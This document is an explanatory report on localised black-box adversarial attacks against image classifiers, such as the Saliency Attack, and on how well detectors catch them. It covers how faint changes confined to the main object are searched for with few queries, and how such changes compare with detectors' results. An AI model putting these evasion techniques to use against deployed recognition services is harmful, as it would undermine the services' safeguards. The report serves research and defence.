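# How well detectors catch localised black-box adversarial examples

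## What is a localised black-box adversarial example, and what does detecting one mean?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. A localised black-box adversarial example is an image changed only in one small region, by an attacker who can see only the model's outputs. A detector is a program that tries to tell such an image from an ordinary one before anyone relies on the model's answer. The usual setting is an online image-recognition service. According to *Saliency Attack* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022), such services often limit a user's queries by time or price, and usually run a detector on incoming images.

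The model is an image classifier, and its input is a list of numbers. A colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels has three values per pixel, or 196,608 in all, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. The classifier computes a score for each possible class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The scores can be raw numbers (logits) or probabilities that add up to 1. A photograph of a dog might get 0.70 for "beagle", 0.20 for "basset" and 0.10 spread over the other classes, so the label is "beagle".

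Call the original image x, its true class y and the altered image x′. For Dai and colleagues an attack succeeds when three conditions hold together:

- the class with the highest score for x′ is not y;
- the distance between x′ and x is at most some small number ε;
- every value in x′ still lies between 0 and 1, so that x′ is a valid image.

This is an untargeted attack, which succeeds if it produces any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Some attacks fix ε and search within that limit for any change that causes a misclassification, while others keep shrinking the change as long as the label stays wrong.

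The distance limit is a proxy for the requirement that a person would still call the picture a beagle, which is harder to write down. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu et al., 2019) distinguishes "imperceptible" changes, which a viewer cannot see, from "inconspicuous" ones, which a viewer may see but not find suspicious. Localised attacks include both kinds.

### What the attacker can see

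In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), includes the training data and the model's architecture in this knowledge, and other definitions also include the model's parameters. An attacker who has the parameters can calculate the gradient, which shows how a tiny change in each of the image's 196,608 values would affect the scores. A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and can only send images and read the predictions that come back. Estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time takes nearly 200,000 queries for a single image, so much of the research on black-box attacks is about using fewer queries.

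Transfer attacks fall between white-box and black-box attacks. The attacker trains a substitute model, or takes an existing one, attacks it with white-box methods, and sends the result to the real target. This can work because adversarial examples made for one model often fool others. Sources disagree on what to call these attacks. *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks in Images* (Dai, 2026), a doctoral thesis that grew partly out of the Saliency Attack work, classes them as "grey-box" because the attacker has the training data. Wiyatno and colleagues class attacks through a substitute model as black-box. The difference matters for detection because a transfer attack may send the target a single image, while a query attack sends hundreds or thousands. From here on, "black-box" means that the attacker has access only to the target's outputs.

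Services differ in how much information their outputs contain. In a score-based attack, the service returns the score of every class. If a trial change lowers the score for "beagle" from 0.70 to 0.66, the attacker knows that the change helped and can build on it. In a label-only (or "decision-based") attack, the service returns only the label. A small change to the original leaves that label as "beagle", so the attacker can't tell which direction to take. As Dai explains, label-only attacks therefore usually start with an image that already has a wrong label and move it step by step towards the original, while checking that the label stays wrong.

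An adaptive attacker knows about the detector and designs the attack with it in mind. NIST treats adaptive attacks as part of the white-box case, but an attacker who can only query the classifier may well have read the paper that describes the detector.

### Measuring a change, and three meanings of "local"

Three measures of distance recur throughout this literature. L0 is the number of values the attacker altered, though some authors count pixels, which hold three values each in a colour image. L2 is the Euclidean size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared alterations. L-infinity is the size of the largest single alteration. The following example applies these measures to four ways of changing a greyscale image of 4 by 4 pixels, with one value per pixel.

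| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scattered pixels, each by 0.5 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| A block of 2 by 2 pixels, each by 0.5 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| A block of 2 by 2 pixels, each by 0.05 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| All sixteen pixels, each by 0.05 | 16 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

One needs at least two of the measures to establish that a change is both small in area and faint. L-infinity is the same for the faint block and the faint change to the whole image, and L0 is the same for the faint block and the strong one.

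The first three rows also illustrate three different kinds of attack called "local". Scattered-pixel attacks change a few pixels, each by a large amount. The extreme case is the One-pixel attack of Su and colleagues, which searches for a single pixel whose change alters the label.

An adversarial patch is a compact, plainly visible block of pixels whose values the attacker can change by any amount. The attacker can design it to work on any image it is placed on. Related attacks use physical objects such as stickers or spectacle frames.

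Another kind of attack makes faint changes to the main object in an image. It alters only pixels in the salient region, the part of the image that a salient-object model marks as standing out, and changes each value by at most a small amount. The Saliency Attack of Dai and colleagues limits each change to 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.

This report focuses on faint changes confined to an image's main object. It covers scattered pixels and patches mostly for comparison, because a detector that catches them may not catch these faint changes. A strongly altered pixel tends to differ from its neighbours, and a patch is a conspicuous region that a detector can search for. A faint change across a dog's ear offers neither clue as plainly. Confining a change to the main object does not by itself make the changed area small. If the dog fills the frame, the salient region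 can be most of the picture.

### How visible a change is

L0, L2 and L-infinity depend only on the change to the pixels, not on the picture underneath. The faint 2 by 2 block would have the same three values whether it fell on clear sky, where all four pixels had the value 0.5, or on fur, where they ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, but it is likely to be easier to see against the sky.

Most apparent distortion, or MAD, is a score that tries to take account of this. Larson and Chandler (2010), in *Most apparent distortion*, built it on the idea that people judge image quality in two ways. When a distortion is barely visible, viewers hunt for it, comparing the picture with the original point by point. When it is obvious, they look past it and try to make out the subject. MAD therefore contains two calculations, both of which compare the altered image with the original:

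- The detection part converts both images to perceived lightness, works out where the local contrast of the picture would hide the error, and adds up the squared error only where it would be visible.
- The appearance part splits both images into bands of coarse and fine detail and compares simple statistics of each band, such as the mean and the variance, with more weight on the coarse bands.

MAD's final score is a weighted geometric mean of the detection and appearance parts, with more weight on detection as the distortion gets fainter. A lower score means a less visible distortion. For example, if the detection part were 20 and the appearance part 45, equal weights would give √(20 × 45) = 30, while a weight of nine tenths on detection would give about 22. These inputs are invented because the 4 by 4 image is too small for MAD's filters.

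Dai and colleagues use MAD as their main measure of visibility because an earlier study by Fezza and colleagues found that, of several measures, it came closest to human raters' judgements of adversarial images. They count an adversarial example as basically imperceptible when its MAD is 30 or less. This cut-off seems to us less well supported than the choice of MAD. They base it on sample pictures with MAD values from 50 down to 10, all made with a single attack that spreads its changes over the whole image, and they call 30 only "roughly enough". These samples cannot show whether 30 is also the limit of visibility for a change concentrated on one object.

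A low MAD also does not imply that a detector will miss the image. Dai distinguishes human imperceptibility from machine imperceptibility, and an image can have either one without the other. For example, people cannot see secret messages hidden in photographs, but steganalysis can find them from faint statistical traces. A detector also has less information than MAD uses, because MAD compares the altered image with the original, while a detector in front of a classifier normally has only the submitted image.

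### Detection as a decision with a threshold

Besides detecting adversarial examples, a defender can harden the classifier or correct the input. Hardening changes the classifier so that small alterations no longer change its label, most often by adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Correction changes the input, for instance by smoothing away fine noise, and accepts the classifier's label for the cleaned copy. Detection leaves the label unchanged and is used to decide whether to trust the input. The service decides separately how to respond, and may refuse the image, pass it to a person or block the account. Wiyatno and colleagues also treat detection separately from methods that make models more robust, though one technique can be used for both. Smoothing, for example, is correction when the system reports the smoothed copy's label, and detection when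 the system compares the labels before and after smoothing and raises an alarm if they differ.

Most detectors compute a suspicion score for each input and flag the input when the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Both rates depend on the threshold the defender chooses.

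| Input | Suspicion scores |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 1.1 |
| Adversarial | 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.8 |

With the threshold at 1.0, the detector flags four of the ten adversarial images and one of the ten clean ones, for a detection rate of 40% and a false-positive rate of 10%. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 doubles the detection rate to 80% but also triples the false-positive rate to 30%. The detector is no better at separating adversarial images from clean ones, because only the threshold has changed.

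A detection rate therefore means little without a false-positive rate. A program that flags every image has a detection rate of 100%. One that flags images by tossing a fair coin detects 50% of adversarial examples on average, but it also flags half of all clean images. So a detector with a 50% detection rate may be no better than guessing if its false-positive rate is also 50%, or fairly useful if that rate is 1%. A low false-positive rate alone also means little, because a program that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of 0%. NIST, writing about anomaly detection in cybersecurity data, points to the need for very low rates of missed attacks together with low rates of false alarms.

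Comparing two detection rates also requires checking which images are in each denominator. Some altered images fail to fool the classifier, so strictly speaking they are not adversarial examples. An evaluation that includes them measures something slightly different from one that leaves them out, and can report a different rate for the same detector and attack.

Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the suspicion score. Feature squeezing compares the classifier's output on an image with its output on simplified copies, on the theory that simplification is more likely to change an adversarial label than a correct one. Trained detectors are second classifiers that learn from examples to separate clean images from adversarial ones, and some borrow their design from steganalysis. Interpretation-based detectors map which pixels contributed most to the label and look for maps unlike those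 of clean images. Detectors for small or local changes look for pixels that are inconsistent with their neighbours, or for a compact region with too much influence on the label.

All of these can judge one image on its own. Stateful detection instead records past queries and looks for suspiciously similar ones, since a black-box attacker typically has to send many near-copies of the same picture to find one that works. It flags a series of queries, so a detection rate has to be specified as per query or per attack, because catching one query in a hundred may be enough to stop an attack that needs a thousand.

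## How does an attack find a small region to change without seeing inside the model?

An attacker with access to a model's gradients can find the pixels that most influence the label and change only those, as the early white-box attack JSMA does. A black-box attacker can't see the gradients and has too few queries to test every pixel. The Saliency Attack of Dai and colleagues first uses a separate model to mark the main object in the picture, which requires no queries to the target. It then searches that region for blocks of pixels that, when changed, lower the target's confidence in the correct label.

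### Marking the object

In the gradient maps that Dai and colleagues show, the influential pixels lie roughly where the main object is, so the attack can use a program that outlines the object instead of a gradient map. They use the Pyramid Feature Attention network (PFA), a salient-object model whose only input is the image. PFA gives each pixel a score between 0 and 1. Pixels that score at least 0.1 form the salient region, and the outline of this region is the mask.

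Methods such as class activation mapping find the regions behind a particular label more precisely than PFA, but they need access to the model's internals or to a substitute that resembles the model. PFA needs neither, but it marks the parts of an image that stand out visually, which may not be what the classifier is labelling.

The exact mask seems to matter little. Dai compared PFA with a second salient-object model, TRACER, at five thresholds from 0.025 to 0.3. The attack's success rate stayed between 89.6% and 93.9%, and its mean MAD between 11.9 and 12.9. The two models' masks sometimes had quite different outlines, but both covered the critical parts, such as a dog's face.

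### The objective

Even inside the mask, an attacker could change each value by any amount up to the limit ε. *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) simplifies the problem by allowing each value to move only up or down by the full ε. If the classifier responded linearly to small changes, the best attack would push every value to one of these extremes. Real classifiers are not linear, but when Moon and colleagues ran a strong white-box attack to convergence, most of its changes also ended up at the extremes.

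The attacker's problem is then to choose sets of values. Dai and colleagues add a third option, leaving a value alone, and allow changes only inside the mask. Their objective is to choose two sets, S⁺ and S⁻, that maximise

F(S⁺, S⁻) = f( x + ε · Σ eᵢ [over i in S⁺] − ε · Σ eᵢ [over i in S⁻] )

where S⁺ and S⁻ both lie inside S and do not overlap. The symbols mean the following:

- x is the original image and ε the limit on each change, as before.
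- S is the salient region, as a set of positions in the image.
- S⁺ is the set of positions whose values go up by ε, and S⁻ the set whose values go down by ε. Everything else keeps its original value.
- eᵢ is an image with a 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else, so adding ε · eᵢ raises that one value by ε.
- f measures how close the altered image is to a wrong label.

To compute f, the attacker first finds the margin, which is the classifier's raw score for the true class minus the highest score among the other classes. The value of f is the negative of the margin, capped at 0. If the true class, "beagle", scores 6.0 and the next highest, "basset", scores 4.8, the margin is 1.2 and f is −1.2. As the margin shrinks, f rises towards 0, which it reaches when another class's score equals the true class's. The attacker can also use the logarithms of the classifier's probabilities in place of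 raw scores, because the difference between two classes is the same either way.

Nobody can solve this problem by trying every combination, because a region of only 100 values with three options each has 3¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

### Searching from large blocks to small ones

The Saliency Attack makes the search manageable by changing whole blocks of pixels together and going into detail only where a block has proved useful. It proceeds as follows:

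1. Divide the image, resized to 256 by 256 pixels, into blocks of 16 by 16, and keep only the parts inside the mask.
2. Query the classifier with each block raised by ε and again with it lowered by ε, and rank the blocks by how far they reduce the margin.
3. Keep the change to the best block if it improves on the best result so far.
4. Split that block into four, reverse the direction of change in each quarter separately, and keep a reversal if it reduces the margin further. Continue down to single pixels, or until no reversal helps.
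5. Go back to the next-best block. Once the blocks of this size give no more progress, start again with blocks half as wide.

Suppose raising the pixel values in a block over the beagle's ear cuts the margin from 1.2 to 0.9, and no other block does better. The search keeps that change and tests the four quarters of that block. Lowering the values in one quarter instead of raising them might bring the margin down to 0.7, and the search would then test smaller blocks inside that quarter. The search stops as soon as the label changes or the queries run out.

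The finer steps only reverse the direction of changes already made, without restoring any pixel to its original value, so the altered area never shrinks. It stays small because the search starts from the untouched image, makes as much progress as it can with one block before adding another, and stops as soon as the attack succeeds. Moon and colleagues' attack also works from coarse blocks to fine ones, but it raises or lowers every value, so the whole image changes.

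Dai tested starting blocks from 128 pixels wide down to 8, and found that smaller blocks made the change less visible but took more queries to rank. In one example, the change covered roughly a dog's whole face with blocks of 128, but only an ear with blocks of 32 or 16. The success rate peaked at 16 and fell at 8, because ranking the blocks left too little of the query budget for the finer search.

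The blocks need not be square. *Superpixel Attack* (Oe, Yamamura and colleagues, 2025) uses superpixels, which are patches that follow the image's own divisions, and a new search method. It reports success rates 2.10% higher on average than existing attacks. *STROKE* (2026) describes an attack that also limits the area it changes but doesn't keep the changes faint, covering parts of the picture with visible, slanted rectangles.

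### How small and how visible the changes are

In the main test, Dai and colleagues attacked Inception v3, a widely used classifier, using 10,000 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They limited each change to 0.05 and each image to 10,000 queries.

The most important comparison is with Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019), which is designed to succeed with as few queries as possible. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each raised or lowered by the full ε. It then resets the change in randomly placed squares to +ε or −ε, keeping each new square that reduces the margin. Nearly every pixel value therefore differs from the original by the full ε throughout the attack.

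Dai and colleagues also built Square-sal and Parsimonious-sal, versions of Square Attack and of Moon and colleagues' Parsimonious Attack that can change only the salient region. TVDBA, another attack in the comparison, includes a measure of structural similarity in its objective to limit visible distortion. The table combines Dai and colleagues' results with the query counts from Dai's thesis.

| Attack on Inception v3 | Success | Success with MAD of 30 or less | Values changed | Mean MAD | Mean queries |
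|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 92.4% | 85.8% | 3.4% | 12.62 | 1,947 |
| Square | 99.6% | 2.4% | 99.0% | 57.74 | 222 |
| Square-sal | 96.0% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 38.65 | 576 |
| Parsimonious | 98.5% | 14.8% | 100.0% | 53.01 | 745 |
| Parsimonious-sal | 96.0% | 12.6% | 35.5% | 45.44 | 843 |
| TVDBA | 96.9% | 23.7% | 19.8% | 37.87 | 699 |

The Saliency Attack fails on more images than any other attack in the table and needs almost nine times as many queries as Square Attack, but it changes only about one value in thirty, an area equal to roughly nine of its 256 starting blocks. Its advantage in visibility depends little on the cut-off of 30. When Dai and colleagues plotted success against the number of queries with cut-offs of 20 and 40, the Saliency Attack led for most of the range. It fell behind only at the start, when attacks that change the whole image succeed quickly on some images.

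The mask alone is much less effective. It reduces the share of values that Square Attack changes from 99.0% to 34.3% and lowers MAD on 94.3% of images, but fewer than a quarter of Square-sal's attempts both succeed and stay within the cut-off. Parsimonious Attack benefits even less. The mask lowers its MAD on 68.1% of images, but the share of its attempts that succeed within the cut-off falls from 14.8% to 12.6%. Both masked attacks change almost the whole salient region.

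The journal version by Dai and colleagues adds the "effective query number", which combines the number of queries with visibility. It divides the mean number of queries by the rate of success within the cut-off. By this measure the Saliency Attack needs 2,282 queries per inconspicuous success, Square-sal 2,526 and Square Attack 9,250. The lead over Square-sal is modest, though the measure counts only queries spent on successful attacks, which favours attacks that fail more often. A service that keeps a record of queries could also detect an attacker who sends nearly 2,000 versions of the same picture.

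The L2 distances are hard to compare across attacks because the two attacks probably ran on images of different sizes. Changing all 196,608 values of a 256 by 256 colour image by 0.05 gives an L2 of 22.17, exactly the figure Dai reports for Parsimonious Attack. The figure for Square Attack is 25.35, which is impossible on an image of that size within the 0.05 limit. The share of values changed is a safer basis for comparison.

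#### A second classifier

The thesis repeats the test on ResNet50, another standard classifier. The Saliency Attack succeeds more often there than on Inception v3 (97.2% of attempts) and needs fewer queries (676 on average), but its changes are larger and easier to see. It alters 5.4% of values, and its mean MAD is 24.53, almost twice the figure for Inception v3. Only 67.3% of attempts both succeed and stay within the cut-off, so about three in ten successes exceed it, compared with one in fourteen on Inception v3.

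This may be because ResNet50 changes its label while the search is still adding large blocks, so the attack stops before it finds smaller ones. Dai does not test this explanation. The Saliency Attack still does far better than its rivals on ResNet50, where Square-sal reaches 22.3% within the cut-off and Square Attack reaches 1.6%. But with a mean MAD this close to 30, the 67.3% figure also depends more on the choice of cut-off.

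#### The revised figure for Boundary Attack

The 2022 preprint and the thesis report different success rates for a competing method, the label-only Boundary Attack. The preprint reports 100% on Inception v3 with 10,000 queries, and the thesis reports 2.1%.

Most of the gap comes from the definition of success. Like most label-only attacks, Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model already mislabels, so it can hardly fail if distance from the original does not matter. Dai now applies the same distance limit of 0.05 as for the other attacks, and explains that Boundary Attack rarely gets that close within 10,000 queries. HSJA, a related attack that the thesis adds, has a success rate of 1.1%. On ResNet50, the two attacks reach 17.4% and 13.8%.

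The thesis seems to do more than recount the old results, because Boundary Attack's mean MAD also rises, from 71.61 to 99.07. Boundary Attack's mean L2 of 79.46 is about three times what the limit would allow, so the distance averages must include images that do not count as successes. The revised success rate is fairer for comparing attacks under a common limit. It also means most of the Boundary Attack images behind the preprint's figures were far more distorted than the other attacks' images were allowed to be.

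### What the mask adds to the search

Dai and colleagues ran the block search on 1,000 images with the mask, without it, and only in the background, to separate the mask's effect from the search's. They also tried a plain greedy search inside the mask, using blocks of a single size. The target was again Inception v3.

| Search | Success | Success with MAD of 30 or less | Values changed | Mean MAD | Mean queries |
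|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement inside the salient region | 93.6% | 86.2% | 3.8% | 12.88 | 1,958 |
| Refinement over the whole image | 95.5% | 79.6% | 4.2% | 16.35 | 2,563 |
| Refinement outside the salient region | 78.2% | 57.0% | 6.5% | 21.58 | 3,128 |
| Greedy search inside the salient region | 56.0% | 50.7% | 4.7% | 12.87 | 2,727 |

Removing the mask enlarges the altered area only slightly, from 3.8% of values to 4.2%, so the refinement accounts for most of the reduction in area. The mask's main benefit is that it reduces the number of queries by about 24%, because the search has fewer blocks to test. It also makes the changes somewhat less visible, but it lowers the success rate by about two percentage points, presumably because the useful pixels in some images lie outside the mask.

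In the examples that Dai and colleagues show, the search ends up with the same or almost the same changes whether or not it uses a mask, so queries alone seem to lead it to the object. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (2016) gives similar evidence for an older attack, a local search that uses only the classifier's outputs. The paper compares the pixels this search picked with a gradient map. More than 23% of the search's choices were among the top tenth of pixels in the map, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

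An image's label can depend on the background as well as the main object. An attacker who can't change the main object still succeeds on 78.2% of images, and 57.0% of attempts succeed within the visibility cut-off. These attacks need more queries and larger changes, but a defender who inspected only the main object would miss them.

The greedy search shows that small changes can be a misleading measure of an attack's strength. Dai and colleagues found that with 16 by 16 blocks, it altered just 0.8% of values and had a mean MAD of 4.84, both far better than the Saliency Attack's results, but it failed on almost two-thirds of the images. Its success rate was highest with 32 by 32 blocks, the setting used in the table.

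### Finding the object with two models

A second group arrived at a similar attack a few months after the preprint. Zhou, Wang and Zhu (2022) argue in *Object-Attentional Untargeted Adversarial Attack* that a salient-object model is not reliable enough alone. In one of their pictures, the model marks a bird's reflection along with the bird. In another, it marks the screen when the correct label is "keyboard".

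The attack therefore also uses YOLOv4, an object detector that draws a box around each object it recognises. The box usually contains the whole object but also some background. The attack changes only pixels that are both in the box and in the salient region marked by HVPNet, a small model. If the box is more than three times as large as this overlap, HVPNet has probably missed part of the object, so the attack uses the whole box.

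The search inside the region is much simpler than the Saliency Attack's. It comes from an existing method, SimBA, which picks one value at random and raises it by 0.2. If this lowers the probability of the true class, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise, it tries lowering the value by 0.2, then moves on to another value. It continues until the label changes or it has made 20,000 queries.

Zhou and colleagues compared this with ordinary SimBA on four classifiers, using 1,000 ImageNet images for each. Restricting the search reduced the mean number of queries by 5% to 9%, with almost no effect on success. The savings grew to 13% to 19% on images from 298 ImageNet classes that match the 80 kinds of object YOLOv4 was trained to recognise. The benefit evidently depends on whether the detector can recognise the object, a limitation that Zhou and colleagues acknowledge.

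Their tests are also relevant to the Saliency Attack, because they ran SimBA with the salient-object mask alone. On ResNet50 and the full range of ImageNet classes, this mask raised the mean number of queries from 1,538 to 1,675 but lowered the median from 1,018 to 950. It seems that most attacks needed fewer queries, while a minority with bad masks needed many more. Adding the box reduced the mean to 1,465. The 24% reduction in queries that Dai and colleagues found may therefore be partly due to their particular mask and search.

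It is harder to say which attack is less visible, because Zhou and colleagues report L2 and two image-quality scores, PSNR and SSIM, but not MAD.

With steps of 0.2, SimBA's mean L2 of 4.04 on ResNet50 implies that it alters roughly 400 values per image, far fewer than the Saliency Attack does. But it changes each value by four times as much as the Saliency Attack allows, and it picks the values one at a time at random. The result is closer to a scattered-pixel attack confined to the object than to a faint change across part of it, so it is probably easier to catch by comparing pixels with their neighbours.

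## Which kinds of detector have these attacks been tested against?

Dai and colleagues tested the Saliency Attack against feature squeezing and a steganalysis classifier that they trained on the attacks themselves. Much of the other evidence comes from papers about detectors, which tend to cover many white-box attacks but only a few black-box ones. Those black-box attacks usually change a few scattered pixels or the whole image. Other detectors examine a classifier's internal features, reconstruct the image or analyse its frequencies. We know of no published rate at which any of them catches a faint change to the main object.

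### What the attack papers tested

Papers on attacks often group detectors with hardened classifiers and methods that clean the input, but results against one kind of defence don't necessarily hold for another. When a query attack runs against a hardened classifier, the scores it receives already reflect the hardening, so the search adjusts to the defence without any redesign. A separate detector normally doesn't affect the scores. An attack can therefore fool a hardened classifier with images that a detector easily flags, or evade a detector but fail against a hardened classifier.

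The table lists the tests researchers have run. Its last two rows draw on *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021), which compares eight detectors. Square Attack is not localised, but several detector papers use it as a black-box test.

| Attack | Kind of change | Tested against | Who adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Faint blocks on the main object | Feature squeezing and a steganalysis classifier | The defender trained the classifier on the attacks |
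| Object-attentional | Scattered values on the main object | Four standard classifiers | Neither side |
| STROKE | Visible slanted rectangles | No detector; two adversarially trained classifiers and PatchGuard | Neither side |
| Pixel (a version of One-pixel that changes several pixels) | A few strongly altered pixels | Eight detectors | The defender trained two detectors on the attack |
| Square | The whole image | The same eight detectors and the two used on the Saliency Attack | The defender trained three detectors on the attack |

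Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack also search for a few pixels to change by a large amount, and CamoPatch searches for a small patch that blends in with the picture. The results for the pixel attack are at best a rough guide to Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack, because their searches may choose different pixels and a different number of them.

The only defences *STROKE* reports results for are hardened classifiers. The attack succeeded on every image against two adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50, using an average of 381 queries on one and 243 on the other. On the ordinary ResNet-50, it succeeded on 98.4% of images and needed an average of 796 queries. It is not very surprising that the hardening failed to help, because the training prepared the classifiers for changes that are small in L2 or L-infinity norm, whereas STROKE paints over pixels completely.

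PatchGuard did better. Its classifier processes small regions of the image separately, and it masks regions that have too much influence on the label. STROKE succeeded on only 55.2% of images against it, with an average of 4,817 queries. That average counts each failure as the full 10,000 queries, so the successful attacks must have taken only about 600 each, much the same as on the ordinary ResNet-50. PatchGuard seems to stop the attack completely on some images and hardly slow it down on others. However, PatchGuard tries to label the image correctly despite the attack, not to detect the attack, so the 44.8% of images on which STROKE failed is not a detection rate.

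Dai and colleagues did not test hardened classifiers. They left for future work adversarial training and distillation, which trains one network to imitate the outputs of another.

### Detectors that read internal features

A neural network classifies an image in layers, each of which turns the image into a new list of numbers, called features. In the last layers, images of the same class tend to have similar features. If an attack changes the label of the beagle photograph to "basset", the features must have left the region that the classifier treats as "beagle", but they may not be where the features of real bassets lie. Internal-feature detectors measure how unusual their new position is.

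In principle this could work well against local attacks, because a change to only the dog's ear has to push the final features across the same boundary as a change to the whole image. Only testing can show whether the features end up in an equally unusual place.

Three of the best-known scores use different definitions of "unusual". In the formulas, φ(x) stands for the features of image x at a chosen layer.

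Kernel density, which Feinman and colleagues proposed for this purpose, measures how crowded the neighbourhood of φ(x) is with training images of the class that the classifier has just assigned:

KD(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ) [over the n training images xᵢ of that class]

The bandwidth σ determines how quickly a training image's contribution to the density shrinks with distance. If σ is 1 and three training bassets lie at distances of 0.5, 1 and 1.5, the density is about 0.42. If they lie at 2, 2.5 and 3, it is about 0.007. The detector treats a low density as a sign of attack. Feinman and colleagues combined the density with a measure of uncertainty, obtained by switching off random parts of the network many times and recording how much the prediction varied.

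Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which Ma and colleagues adapted to this problem, depends on how the distances to the nearest neighbours grow:

LID(x) = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ log( rᵢ / rₖ ) ] [over i from 1 to k]

Here rᵢ is the distance from φ(x) to its i-th nearest neighbour among clean images, and rₖ is the distance to the furthest of the k neighbours. With four neighbours at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, LID is about 1.7. With neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 12.5. The second pattern is typical of a high-dimensional space, where most of a ball's volume is near its outer edge, so most neighbours are almost equally far away. The theory is that clean images lie close to a low-dimensional surface and an attack pushes the features off it into the larger space around it, so a high LID suggests an attack.

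The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues measures the distance to the nearest class average, after allowing for how much each feature normally varies:

M(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

The average features of class c are μ_c, and the matrix C records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Suppose one feature has a variance of 4, another has a variance of 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated. A shift of 1 in the first adds 0.25 to the score M, while the same shift in the second adds 4. The detector treats a large M as a sign of attack, so it can pick up a small shift in a direction where clean images hardly vary.

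Kernel density and the Mahalanobis score both penalise distance from known examples. The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a single oval cloud, with the same shape for every class, while kernel density assumes no shape but needs enough training images nearby. LID depends on the relative distances to neighbours, so doubling the distance to every neighbour leaves it unchanged.

### Results on scattered pixels and on Square Attack

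Aldahdooh and colleagues tested kernel density (with the uncertainty measure) and LID, but not the Mahalanobis detector. They also tested three other detectors that use internal features: DNR, SFAD and NIC. DNR trains new classifiers on the features of several layers and flags an image if their combined confidence is low. SFAD is similar, but it first processes the features with noise and compression, and it also flags an image if its own label differs from the original model's. NIC learns what clean features look like at each layer and how they change from one layer to the next.

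The attacker in these tests knew nothing about the detectors. The detection rates count only images that fooled the classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues trained the kernel density and LID detectors separately on each attack they were tested against. This training favours the defender, who in practice may not know which attack to expect. DNR, SFAD and NIC were trained only on clean images.

The table gives results on two datasets of photographs, CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels, ten classes) and Tiny ImageNet (64 by 64 pixels, 200 classes). Each cell gives the detection rate, then the false-positive rate, in per cent. MagNet, in the last row, works by reconstruction.

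| Detector | Pixel, CIFAR-10 | Square, CIFAR-10 | Pixel, Tiny ImageNet | Square, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density and uncertainty | 61.9 / 8.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 33.1 / 5.1 |
| LID | 86.9 / 7.3 | 85.8 / 4.7 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 89.3 / 4.5 |
| DNR | 34.2 / 10.1 | 52.9 / 10.0 | not tested | not tested |
| SFAD | 89.8 / 10.9 | 93.9 / 10.9 | 77.2 / 16.4 | 75.7 / 16.4 |
| NIC | 54.4 / 10.1 | 61.9 / 10.1 | 100.0 / 10.1 | 100.0 / 10.1 |
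| MagNet | 0.9 / 0.8 | 94.0 / 0.8 | 0.7 / 0.9 | 81.7 / 0.9 |

The Square columns show results for a strong change to the whole image. Aldahdooh and colleagues let Square Attack change each value by between 32 and 80 steps out of 255, compared with about 13 in the Saliency Attack. Detecting Square Attack is therefore not evidence that a detector would catch a faint change to one object. The attack in the pixel columns is closer to such a change in area but not in strength, because it changes a few pixels by large amounts. Aldahdooh and colleagues do not report how many pixels it changed.

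LID shows that a detector can work against an attack on one dataset and fail against the same attack on another. It caught 86.9% of pixel attacks on CIFAR-10 but none on Tiny ImageNet, where, after training on the pixel attack, it labelled every image clean. Yet it caught 89.3% of Square attacks on Tiny ImageNet. Aldahdooh and colleagues attribute LID's weakness on Tiny ImageNet to the larger number of dimensions and the noisier images, but neither prevented it from catching Square Attack. Presumably the pixel attack changed the features too little for the detector to learn the difference.

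Detection is likely to be harder on full-size photographs. Aldahdooh and colleagues collected ImageNet results from other papers and found that LID had an average detection rate of 82%, with a false positive rate of around 14.5%. NIC detected ImageNet attacks well but flagged 14.6% of clean images on ResNet50. These figures cover a mixture of attacks, with no separate rate for sparse or local ones.

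Aldahdooh and colleagues found that NIC caught 100% of every attack they ran on Tiny ImageNet, white-box and black-box, but only 54.4% of pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. We are cautious about the perfect score because we suspect that NIC was responding to something other than the attack that all the altered images had in common, though they report no test of this.

Apart from that result, SFAD has the best record on scattered pixels. It caught 100% of these attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 94.0% on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It also flagged between 10.8% and 16.4% of clean images across the four collections. These figures come from SFAD's inventors, Aldahdooh and colleagues, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

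They attribute SFAD's success against black-box attacks mainly to its use of confidence. This seems plausible, because many query attacks stop once the label changes, when the classifier only slightly favours the wrong label. SFAD did much worse on CIFAR-10 against PGD, a white-box attack that keeps increasing the classifier's error after that point. When PGD could change each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, SFAD caught 29.5% of the attacked images. Against one L2-limited version of PGD, its detection rate and false-positive rate were both about 11%.

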